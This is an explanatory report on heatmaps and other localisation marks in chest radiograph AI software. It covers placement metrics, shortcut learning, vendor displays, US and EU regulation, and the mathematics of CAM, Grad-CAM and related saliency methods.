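# Heatmaps as a check on AI findings in radiology

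## What a heatmap is supposed to let a radiologist check

Radiology AI software analyses a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and reports which abnormalities the image probably contains. Many products also mark where the abnormality should be, either on the image or beside it. The mark can be a box, an outline, an arrow or a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay whose intensity shows how strongly each area is associated with the reported finding.

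The radiologist still has to decide whether the AI's finding is right, and a probability alone gives little basis for that decision. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) compares it to a pathology report that consists only of the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the hope that a heatmap will let a physician see whether the model relies on the areas the physician would examine or on irrelevant ones.

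*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) mentions a situation in which checking the heatmap would be useful. Physicians treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a drain, which shows up on later radiographs. A model trained on those radiographs may learn to detect drains instead of air. If its heatmap highlighted the drain, the radiologist would have a reason to set the finding aside. The model might also miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has no drain yet, and then there would be no finding or heatmap to inspect.

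### One radiograph, from scanner to report

Suppose a hospital sends a breathless patient's frontal chest radiograph to the AI software. The software standardises the image, often by shrinking it. Zech and colleagues reduced theirs to 224 by 224 pixels, less than a tenth of the width of a typical original, and warned that shrinking can remove important details.

A convolutional neural network passes small learned filters over the image in layer after layer and turns the pixels into a score for each finding. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a version of the commercial product Lunit INSIGHT CXR that is one such network. Its final layer has ten channels for ten findings, including pneumothorax, lung nodules, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

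For the breathless patient, the software might score pneumothorax at 0.82, a nodule at 0.10 and everything else lower. A finding counts as positive if its score passes a threshold. *G4 & the balanced metric family* gives 50% as a common choice, and at that setting the software would flag only the pneumothorax. It would then draw a mark, say near the top of the left lung. The radiologist looks there for the thin line of the lung's edge and either adds the pneumothorax to the report or dismisses it.

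When the software flags a pneumothorax, the result is a true positive if the patient has one and a false positive if not. When the software flags nothing, the result is a true negative if the patient doesn't have the condition and a false negative if the patient does. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

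In a hypothetical set of 1,000 radiographs, 50 show a pneumothorax. Software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% would flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the 140 flagged radiographs would be false alarms, and a mark is meant to make it easier for the radiologist to tell them from the real cases. The five missed radiographs would have no mark for pneumothorax.

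Lowering the threshold would catch more of those five but also add false alarms. Because this balance depends on the threshold the developer chooses, studies often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC describes the software's performance over many patients, so a radiologist can't use it to check whether the finding on the screen is wrong.

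### Marks computed afterwards and marks learned from drawings

Two marks that look much alike can come from models with very different training. The difference starts with the labels.

Most large collections of chest radiographs carry image-level labels, which list the findings in each image but, as Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, don't show where a lesion is. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 radiographs and 14 disease labels, which a program extracted from the written radiology reports. A model trained on such labels is an image-level classifier, which outputs a score such as "pneumonia, 0.7" but no location. To get a heatmap, the developer applies a saliency method, which works backwards from the trained model to the areas of the image that influenced its score. Grad-CAM, the most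 used saliency method in medical imaging, does this by weighting the model's last internal feature maps by their effect on the score. Because the training labels didn't include locations, any location information in the heatmap is a by-product of the model learning whether a finding is present.

A model can instead be trained on locations. For *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022), 17 radiologists drew rectangles around 22 kinds of abnormality on 18,000 radiographs from two hospitals in Vietnam. Three radiologists independently labelled each of the 15,000 training images. For the 3,000 test images, two radiologists with more experience also reviewed the three sets of annotations and settled the disagreements. This work is slow and expensive, so such collections are smaller. Other collections have outlines instead of rectangles. Matsuo and colleagues list one with 12,047 radiographs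 on which radiologists traced the extent of any pneumothorax. A model that learns from these drawings outputs a box or outline directly. This trained mark amounts to a prediction of where radiologists would draw.

The trained mark can reasonably be expected to be better placed, since its developers fitted it to radiologists' own drawings, but it need not have anything to do with the probability printed next to it. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* evaluates a version of the commercial product Annalise CXR that contains three networks: one recognises the type of view, another classifies the findings and a third outlines them. The outline can therefore fit the abnormality closely while the classifier's score depends on something else in the image. A heatmap computed from the classifier is at least an attempt to describe the classifier.

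### Measuring whether a mark is in the right place

Researchers score a mark by comparing it with an outline that radiologists have drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two shapes share, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A heatmap has no edge, so someone must first choose a cut-off that turns its colours into a shape. The hit rate, which needs no cut-off, is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline.

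IoU and the hit criterion can disagree about which of two heatmaps is better. For example, the radiologists' outline might cover 100 squares of a grid laid over a radiograph. Map A covers 500 squares, including all 100 in the outline. The shared area is 100 squares and the total is 500, so the IoU is 0.20. Map A's hottest square lies inside the outline, so the map counts as a hit. Map B covers 100 squares, 60 of them inside the outline. The total is now 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 squares, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, more than twice that of map A. But map B's hottest square is one of the 40 outside the outline, so the map counts as a miss.

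Real maps can also score differently on the two measures. In the 2022 chest X-ray benchmark by Adriel Saporta and colleagues, one map counted as a hit despite an IoU of 0.078.

The best measure depends on the use. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, recommends IoU when a rough outline of the structure is needed, and distinguishes this from uses in which only the position matters. A radiologist who needs to know where to look is closer to the second case. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists several weaknesses of IoU. It ignores shape and the distance between centres, and it does not account for differences between the outlines two radiologists would draw. If the IoU required for success is low, a very large mark can pass.

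Any measure of placement is also informative only for images in which the abnormality is present, although a radiologist most needs help when it may be absent. If the AI finding is false, the radiologists have drawn no region to compare with the heatmap. Every map then has an IoU of zero and none can score a hit, so neither measure can be used to distinguish a misleading map from a harmless one.

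### Three questions about one mark

Placement is one property of a mark among several, and a good result for one property does not carry over to the others. The evidence on heatmaps has to keep three questions apart:

- **Localization:** does the mark lie where radiologists say the abnormality is? Testing this takes radiologists' outlines.
- **Faithfulness:** does the mark reflect what the model's output depends on, whether or not that is the abnormality? Testing this takes access to the model, because someone has to change the model or the image and see whether the map changes accordingly.
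- **Verification:** can a reader use the mark to decide whether a particular finding is right? Testing this takes readers, and it takes wrong findings for them to catch.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation matches what a clinician expects. A map that correctly shows a model's reliance on a scanner artefact is faithful but implausible. A map can also cover the lesion but have little to do with the model's computation, which makes it plausible but unfaithful. The review considers this case more worrying because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

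Even a faithful map may be of little use for verification. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's recommendation is correct, and that most explanations, particularly those that describe the AI's reasoning, don't allow this. On this view, the value of a mark on a radiograph would depend on the finding. A mark over a supposed nodule directs the radiologist to a small spot, where a closer look may reveal a blood vessel crossing a rib. A mark over a supposedly enlarged heart helps less, because the radiologist can already find the heart and still has to judge from its size whether it is enlarged.

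The three answers also differ in the case of the enlarged heart. In the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech examined heatmaps from a network trained on NIH radiographs. In one patient with cardiomegaly, the map covered the enlarged heart, as it should, but it also had high values over the word PORTABLE and over the letter L that technicians use to mark the patient's left side. Technicians take portable radiographs at the bedside of patients too sick to travel to the X-ray room, and many of those patients have advanced heart disease. The network had apparently learned to treat a bedside radiograph as evidence of an enlarged heart. In a second patient, whose radiograph came from a regular machine, the area around the marker lowered the network's score for cardiomegaly.

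A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself, is called a shortcut. A model can score well by using one. In the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues pooled from two hospital systems, 34.2% of the radiographs from one system were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the other. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

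Zech's heatmap highlighted the marker. If a product displayed only the hottest area, the colour over the marker could disappear while the colour over the heart remained. If the marker then pushed the score over the threshold on a bedside radiograph of a patient with a normal-sized heart, the colour would be on the heart, where a radiologist would expect it. The map would not show the marker's effect on the score or give any warning that the finding was false. A radiologist who measured the heart against the width of the chest would catch the error with or without the map.

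Displaying the whole map would not always fix this. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital system a radiograph came from, they found that on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH radiograph were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner or of the image processing run through most of the picture, presumably including the heart. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the model responded to the outline of the heart or to the grain of the image in the same place.

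A heatmap that highlights the wrong areas can also lead a radiologist to reject a correct finding. One of the pneumonia radiographs in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* showed suspicious changes in the lower right lung. The network gave two of the most concerning spots negative values and drew its strongest support from the lower edges of the frame, yet it correctly ranked the patient as high risk, at the 97.5th percentile.

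Readers can make two kinds of error that are easily confused. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. It can occur without a heatmap, as when a radiologist accepts a false pneumothorax because of a number, or stops searching because the software reported nothing. False reassurance is the extra trust that a mark, or the lack of one, gives without good reason, as when colour over a normal heart makes a false report of cardiomegaly look better supported. Counting how often readers agree with wrong AI findings therefore measures only automation bias. To measure the mark's added effect, an experimenter has to show readers the same wrong findings with and without it.

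## What vendors display and what regulators allow or require

The mark a radiologist sees beside an AI finding depends on the vendor's design and on what the local regulator permits. Two companies whose products mark findings in other countries sell versions without marks in the United States.

### What appears on the screen

The Korean company Lunit sells INSIGHT CXR, which marks lesions with heatmaps, contour maps or both. According to Sectra's product listing, *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, the software also provides an abnormality score, which reflects how probable the lesions are, and a report summarising the results for each finding. At a Korean hospital that introduced an earlier version in March 2020, the software showed a heatmap only for lesions that scored above 15%. If the score is read as a probability, a lesion that scores 16% is probably absent, but the radiologist would still see a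 heatmap.

The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) describes software from Annalise, an Australian brand owned by Harrison.ai, that looks for 124 findings on chest radiographs. In the company's own viewer, which opens beside the hospital's image viewer, a purple overlay covers the area of the selected finding. A second version of the results, which the hospital can keep with the patient's images, outlines the area instead. If the software can determine only the side of the body, it draws an arrow on the left, the right or both.

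Below the image, a bar shows the score for the finding, the threshold and a 95% confidence interval. The software lists a finding only if its score is above the threshold, which each hospital sets with the company's help. According to the *Annalise CXR Viewer User Training Materials*, the company favours sensitivity for some critical findings, including pneumothorax and lung nodules, and tells users to expect some false positives.

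According to the user guide, the software calculates the confidence interval by adding a fixed number to the score and subtracting the same number from it. If that number is the same for every patient, the interval gives no information about a radiograph beyond how far its score is from the threshold, although it looks like a measure of certainty about the individual patient. A blurred image and a sharp one with equal scores would get equal intervals.

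According to the list at the end of the guide, the software can mark the location of 52 of the 124 findings. Annalise explains that it leaves out the mark where the location is "obvious to the clinician". That is fair for an enlarged heart but harder to accept for a calcified granuloma smaller than 5 mm, a tiny scar-like spot in the lung. The software can report one without marking it, although checking the report mostly means finding the spot.

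A missing mark is therefore hard to interpret. The score may have fallen below the threshold, the finding may be one of the 72 that never get a mark, or the hospital may have chosen not to display it. The list of findings also has a maximum length in the version the hospital keeps with the patient's images. When the list is too long, the software drops the lowest-priority findings first and shows only how many it left out.

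One mark can also belong to several findings. In one example from the training materials, a single region has three candidate labels: a solitary nodule, a solitary mass, and multiple masses or nodules. In another, the software gives a low score to a simple pleural effusion and a high score to a loculated one (fluid trapped in a pocket). The company asks users to choose between such labels by clinical judgement, and the mark can't help them because it is the same for every label.

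ChestView US, made by the French company Gleamer, draws boxes around regions of a radiograph. In the clearance summary published by the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025), Gleamer describes two thresholds. A region that passes only the lower threshold gets a dotted box, and one that passes both gets a solid box. Each box has one of four labels: nodule, consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air), pleural space abnormality, or abnormality of the mediastinum or hila (the central structures between and beside the lungs). If no region passes either threshold, the image shows the words "NO CHESTVIEW ROI", where ROI means region of interest, and a reminder of what the software looks for. A radiograph with a broken rib could also show those words, because the software does not look for fractures.

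Gleamer tested the software without readers on 3,884 cases and reported sensitivity and specificity at both thresholds. The table uses those figures to estimate how reliable dotted and solid boxes would be in a hypothetical set of 20,000 radiographs, 5% of which show the abnormality.

| Strongest box on the radiograph | Nodule present | No nodule | Pleural abnormality present | No pleural abnormality |
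|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 482 | 114 | 870 | 475 |
| Dotted | 347 | 722 | 22 | 190 |
| None | 171 | 18,164 | 108 | 18,335 |

A solid nodule box would be right about four times in five and a dotted one about one time in three. For pleural abnormalities, a solid box would be right about two times in three and a dotted one only about one time in ten. The one-in-ten figure is rough because it depends on a small difference between the results at the two thresholds. The dotted line looks the same for both findings, so a radiologist can't tell from the line alone that its reliability differs. The counts are also for whole radiographs, so a box in the right lung would count as correct even if the nodule were in the left.

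The Indian company Qure.ai also uses boxes in its product qXR-Detect, as a picture in Imaging Technology News (2026) shows. The software assigns each suspicious region to one of six broad categories, such as lung, pleura or bone. A "lung" box leaves more of the diagnosis to the radiologist than a "nodule" box does.

The mammography product Saige-Dx assigns each box a level of suspicion that the finding is malignant, according to the device database of Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA's records. The software then uses these results to derive a level for the whole case. The boxes and the overall score are therefore parts of one calculation, unlike in the version of Annalise CXR that uses separate networks for the two.

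Vendors disclose little about how they compute the marks. In its user guide, Annalise mentions convolutional neural networks trained on over 750,000 chest X-ray studies. In its summary, Gleamer describes the method only as "supervised deep learning". From descriptions like these, a radiologist can't tell whether the model was trained to produce the marks or a saliency method generated them.

### Pointing, explaining and verifying

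Vendors make three claims about their marks. The most modest is that a mark points to a location. Lunit, for example, describes INSIGHT CXR as an aid for detecting, localizing, identifying and characterizing suspicious findings.

Gleamer (2025) claims in its press release about the US clearance that highlighting regions on the image "significantly enhances explainability and confidence in detections" compared with software that only sorts cases by urgency. A box shows the radiologist which part of the image a finding refers to, but not what raised the score, so it explains the finding only in a limited sense.

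Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit because readers may also become more confident in false findings. Readers in Gleamer's clearance study rated their certainty, but the public summary gives no separate results for cases where the software was wrong.

Harrison.ai comes closest to claiming that marks help with verification. In *Introduction to CXR* (2026), its guide to the current chest X-ray product, the company recommends using the viewer beside the hospital's own system "to interrogate the findings listed". The viewer shows only a compressed copy of the radiograph, so the radiologist has to use the mark to locate the finding and then check it on the full image. The company also writes that the confidence bar adds "a human element" to the AI output, although the model computes the number the bar shows.

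In the clearance summary for qXR-Detect from FDA (2026), Qure.ai writes that the marked image "facilitates the confirmation" of a suspicious region. This wording covers only confirmation, but verification also includes rejecting false findings. A mark that helped radiologists confirm both true and false findings would make them agree with the software more often without making them more accurate.

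Annalise lets hospitals switch on a feedback mode that has one button for rejecting a finding and another for reporting that its localization is wrong.

All these vendors warn against relying on their software alone. Annalise tells clinicians to review the output together with the original images and all other relevant clinical information, and says the device does not provide a direct diagnosis. Qure.ai forbids users to treat the output of qXR-Detect as the primary interpretation. The distributor Incepto warns on its *Insight CXR* page that Lunit's product "shall not be used alone" to recommend care. These warnings concern the output as a whole, so radiologists have to work out for themselves what they can and can't conclude from a mark.

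The prescribed order of reading may matter more than a general warning, because a radiologist who has already formed an opinion can compare a false mark with it. FDA cleared both ChestView US and qXR-Detect as concurrent aids, so the radiologist can see the boxes during the first look at the image. *qXR-LN*, an entry in the US device register AccessGUDID, describes Qure.ai's nodule software as a second reader, which conventionally means that the physician reads the radiograph first and consults the marks afterwards.

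### Why some US versions have no marks

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The software's legal class depends partly on whether it marks the image. Two classes matter most for chest radiographs.

Section 892.2070 of the federal device regulations covers the first class, medical image analysers. The rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *qXR-Detect*, applies to software that marks, highlights or otherwise draws attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. A manufacturer may not market such a device for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. ChestView US and qXR-Detect belong to this class.

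The second class, in section 892.2080, is for triage software, which alerts clinicians to images that may need urgent attention. When FDA (2020) added this class to the regulations, it specified that such a device does not mark or highlight a specific location in the original image or direct users' attention to one. The version of the rule that FindLaw (2025) reproduced in January 2025 still included this restriction.

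Lunit's software and Annalise Enterprise therefore display results differently in the United States than in other markets. Lunit says that INSIGHT CXR, the product with the heatmap, has a European CE mark but no FDA clearance. For the US market, Lunit has INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for pleural effusion and pneumothorax. It gives a result for the whole case and, according to Innolitics, does not direct attention to any part of the image. Innolitics' US record for Annalise Enterprise contains the same restriction, although the product's user guide for other markets describes overlays, outlines and arrows.

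Because of the restriction, triage software doesn't show radiologists where to look when it raises an alert. This avoids the risk that a box in a plausible place could make a false alert more convincing, but it also removes information that radiologists could use to check the alert.

A third class covers software that both detects and helps diagnose. Lunit describes its mammography product INSIGHT MMG this way. FDA had applied the classification since May 2018, but the order adding it to the regulations took effect only on June 13, 2025, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

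In October 2025 a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt these three classes, along with a fourth for purely diagnostic software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a dispute over the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice changes in such software that could affect safety, either by looking at the accompanying images or through routine testing.

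FDA rejected this, saying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software's output matches the true state of disease until after a misdiagnosis. In screening mammography, a physician often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The argument applies to a marked finding as much as to a score alone. A box shows the physician which tissue the software flagged as suspicious, but the image may not contain enough information to determine whether that tissue is cancer.

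### What the clearance files measure

The US rule for image analysers requires manufacturers to show that the device improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. The evidence must be based on measures of diagnostic accuracy such as sensitivity and specificity. Manufacturers must also describe the situations in which the device may fail. The rule does not separately require them to show that the mark is in the right place, that it reflects the model's reasoning or that it helps readers recognise false findings.

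Manufacturers therefore vary in what they report about their marks. For ChestView US, Gleamer reported case-level AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.97 for the software alone. The public summary has no figure for how well the boxes fit.

In Gleamer's reader study, radiologists and emergency physicians each read 240 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. With the software, the radiologists' AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.059, depending on the type of abnormality, and the emergency physicians' by 0.099 to 0.158. These gains came from the whole package of boxes, labels and line styles. The study didn't test a plain list of findings, which might have helped readers as much.

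Qure.ai did report how well qXR-Detect locates abnormalities. It used the wAFROC, a relative of the AUROC that takes location into account. The underlying curve plots the share of abnormalities that a mark correctly locates against the share of normal images with a false mark. The weighting stops images with many abnormalities from dominating the result. The software alone had an aggregate score of 0.839, where 1 is perfect.

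The results by category show why detection and localization need separate tests. Hardware, such as tubes and implants, had the highest AUROC of the six categories, at 0.958, but the lowest wAFROC, at 0.771. The two measures have different scales, so the change in rank is more informative than the drop in value. Of the six categories, the software was best at detecting hardware and worst at locating it. A hospital that saw only the AUROCs would expect the hardware boxes to be the most reliable.

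Qure.ai's reader study addresses errors more directly. Eighteen radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors read 301 radiographs with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. With the software, their wAFROC rose from 0.689 to 0.751, though for hardware it rose only from 0.723 to 0.733. Their false marks fell by about a fifth, from 0.418 to 0.330 per image, and their sensitivity rose from 89% to 93%.

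That is good evidence for the product, but the false alarms could have fallen for two reasons. Readers may have inspected the software's false boxes and rejected them, which would be verification. Or the software may have drawn nothing over normal areas that the readers would otherwise have called abnormal, and the readers followed it. In the second case, they benefited from trusting the software, and the same trust would hurt them where it was wrong. The summary does not give the readers' decisions on the software's false boxes separately, which Qure.ai would have had to report to distinguish the two cases.

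The mark can also change after clearance. FDA approved a plan that lets Qure.ai, without a new 510(k) submission, retrain the model on new data or replace the part that extracts image features with a vision transformer. Each new version must first pass tests against criteria set in advance. For the change of architecture, those tests include sensitivity for individual boxes. Qure.ai must tell users about the update, but a radiologist who had learned where the old boxes tended to go wrong might have to learn this again for the new ones.

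In June 2024, FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine learning devices. The regulators recommend that developers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, where available, its logic. The principles are not binding, and a vendor can follow them without displaying a heatmap.

### What the EU AI Act adds

In the European Union, AI software for radiology must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation. Incepto's page lists Lunit INSIGHT CXR in risk class IIa, with BSI as its notified body, the outside organisation that assesses whether a device conforms to the rules. Under the AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment, so most software that marks findings on radiographs would be high-risk.

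Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, in this case hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain its output. A vendor could use a heatmap to help meet these requirements. But "where applicable" leaves room for products without one, and the article sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

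Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of this tendency, to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it, as a radiologist does when dismissing a false pneumothorax.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Neither article requires vendors to show that radiologists reject more wrong AI findings with a mark than without one.

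## How heatmaps are computed and what they can show in principle

The method used to compute a heatmap determines whether a radiologist can justifiably take the coloured part of a lung for the area that led the software to its finding, as they naturally will. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) describes class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM as the default methods for chest radiographs. Both reuse numbers that the network has already computed to produce its score.

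### From feature maps to a coloured overlay

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid over the image, with high values where a particular pattern occurs. The network learns these patterns in training and nobody labels them, so one pattern may correspond to the edge of a collapsed lung, another to a drain, and many to nothing a radiologist could name.

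Many networks then average each feature map into a single number. To get the score for pneumothorax, the network multiplies the average of each feature map A_k by a learned weight w_k, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. A pattern raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the same weights can locate the evidence. Instead of averaging each feature map first, they multiplied all its cells by its weight and added the weighted maps cell by cell:

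M = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … 

M is the class activation map. The table shows its calculation for a toy network with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature map A₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 × A₁ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| −0.5 × A₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
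| Map M | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| M without negative values | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both feature maps have an average of 1, so the score is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The usual formula for turning a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), gives 0.75. The heatmap attributes this result to the top left of the image.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to networks that don't average their feature maps by replacing the learned weights with gradients. A cell's gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the cell's value rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells of a feature map and uses the result as that map's weight.

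In the toy network, raising any cell of A₁ by 1 raises the average of A₁ by a quarter and the score by 1.5/4 = 0.375. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 0.375 and −0.125, and the map is a quarter of M. This factor disappears when the software scales the colours. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirmed the match on eight radiographs. After they corrected for the constant factor, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, while the highest value was 31.25.

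Before display, the software usually sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the highest is 1. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values to keep only the features that raise the score, assuming that the others probably belonged to other objects in a photograph. This assumption fits radiographs less well, because findings don't exclude one another and a negative value can be evidence against the finding itself. A standard Grad-CAM overlay would not highlight the marker that lowered the cardiomegaly score in Zech's second patient.

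The two steps also remove the connection between the colours and the strength of the finding. If all values in the toy feature maps were a tenth as large, the score would be 0.2 and the probability 0.55. If the two cells with a value of 2 in A₂ had a value of 10 instead, M would be 6, −5, −5 and 0, the score would be −0.9 and the probability 0.29. Both overlays would be the same as the original, with full colour at the top left and none elsewhere. A developer can avoid this by tying the colours to the score, but then the colours repeat information the score already gives.

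### Why the map adds up to the score

The total of M in the table is 4. The toy network has 4 cells, and its score minus its bias is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. For networks that average their last feature maps and then apply a single layer of weights, the same relation always holds:

total of M = number of cells × (score − bias)

The score minus the bias is the weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, and each average is a total divided by the number of cells. Multiplying by the number of cells therefore gives the weighted sum of the totals, which is M's total. Zhou and colleagues used sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero, so in their version the score equals the map's total.

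The map thus shows how each part of the image contributed to the score, and it can expose a mistake if a region that should be irrelevant contributed. But the values add up to the score whether or not the score is right, so the fact that they do is no evidence that it is right. If the software gives a healthy patient a high score for pneumothorax, the map has to contain strong positive values somewhere. A radiologist who treats the bright overlay as further evidence on top of the high probability is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

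Chapagai and colleagues use this identity in a study of classifier errors at new hospitals and describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score. They also point out that the identity fixes the total amount of evidence but not its location. A map with all its positive values outside the chest could have the same total of 4. Any new information the map adds for the radiologist is therefore in the location of the evidence.

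The identity applies to the complete map. Removing negative values breaks it, and in the example raises the total from 4 to 6. The identity also depends on the network's design. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the common networks with the required structure. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, often have no averaging step. Qure.ai's approved update plan allows a switch to a vision transformer, and a heatmap from such a model would need its own justification.

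### One cell is wider than a nodule

A feature map is much coarser than the image. In the DenseNet-121 network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes a grid of 10 by 10 cells. If the radiograph shows a field 35 cm wide, each cell is 35 mm wide, and a round nodule 10 mm across covers about 6% of a cell's area. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech and colleagues used, the same network would produce a 7 by 7 grid with cells 50 mm wide.

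Software enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the radiograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between the centres of neighbouring cells with intermediate values. Halfway between the centres of a cell with the value 6 and a neighbour with the value 0, the overlay has the value 3. The overlay therefore shows smooth patches that fade at their edges. This fading comes from the enlargement, but a radiologist may mistake it for the outline of a lesion or for uncertainty about where the lesion ends.

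Qiu measured the effect for a 7 by 7 grid, on radiographs in which a radiologist had boxed the abnormality. When he turned the maps from a DenseNet-121 into boxes, the median CAM box covered 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's box, and the median Grad-CAM box covered 2.80 times. A box 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's can have an intersection over union of at most 1/5.92, or 0.17, however well it is centred. Because CAM and Grad-CAM should give the same map for this network apart from scaling, later steps, such as the treatment of negative values, probably account for the roughly twofold difference in box size, with no change in the model.

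A finer grid can improve localization but make classification less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed some layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one, and added a new convolutional layer in their place. On everyday photographs, the share of images for which none of the network's five best guesses had both the right label and a well-placed box fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the share for which its top guess had the wrong label rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. A developer of radiology software who wants sharper heatmaps from an image-level classifier may face a similar trade-off.

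Turning a heatmap into a box can also hide abnormalities. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. On a radiograph with two separate nodules, this rule would box only one.

Colour in one cell of the grid can also be due to something several cells away. Every layer of the network combines information from neighbouring positions, so a cell's value depends on a much larger area than the patch of image beneath it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which only the top five of the 14 rows of the last feature maps could affect the score. These rows make up 36% of the grid, but they carried information from the upper 76% of the image.

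### Other ways to compute a heatmap

**Occlusion** covers part of the image with a patch, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Repeating this across the image gives a map of the areas the score depends on. The method is easy to understand and works with any model, but it is slow. Moving a 32-by-32-pixel patch across a 320-by-320-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels requires 1,369 runs, whereas Grad-CAM requires one run and part of a backward pass. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) names this slowness as the method's major limitation. A grey patch on a lung also resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may change because of the patch itself and not because of what it covers.

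**Integrated gradients** compares the image with a baseline, often an all-black image. It blends the baseline into the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient across the steps, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The results for all pixels add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the radiograph gets an attribution of zero because its value doesn't differ from the baseline. Air appears dark on a radiograph, so the map will tend to leave out the pocket of air that defines a pneumothorax.

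**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into small regions of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them and records the network's score for each combination. It then fits a simple model in which each region adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the score, and colours the regions by those amounts. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 combinations per image and replaced the hidden regions with zeros. The map depends on how the software draws the regions, and the additive model can fit poorly when the network responds to several regions together.

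**SHAP** uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, with the parts of the image as players and the score as the payout. Each part receives the average change in the score when it is added to the parts already present, across all possible orders of adding them. A 320 by 320 image has 102,400 pixels and far too many possible orders to try, so the software has to sample or group pixels. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) argues that, for complex models, SHAP averages over so many interactions that the result is meaningless.

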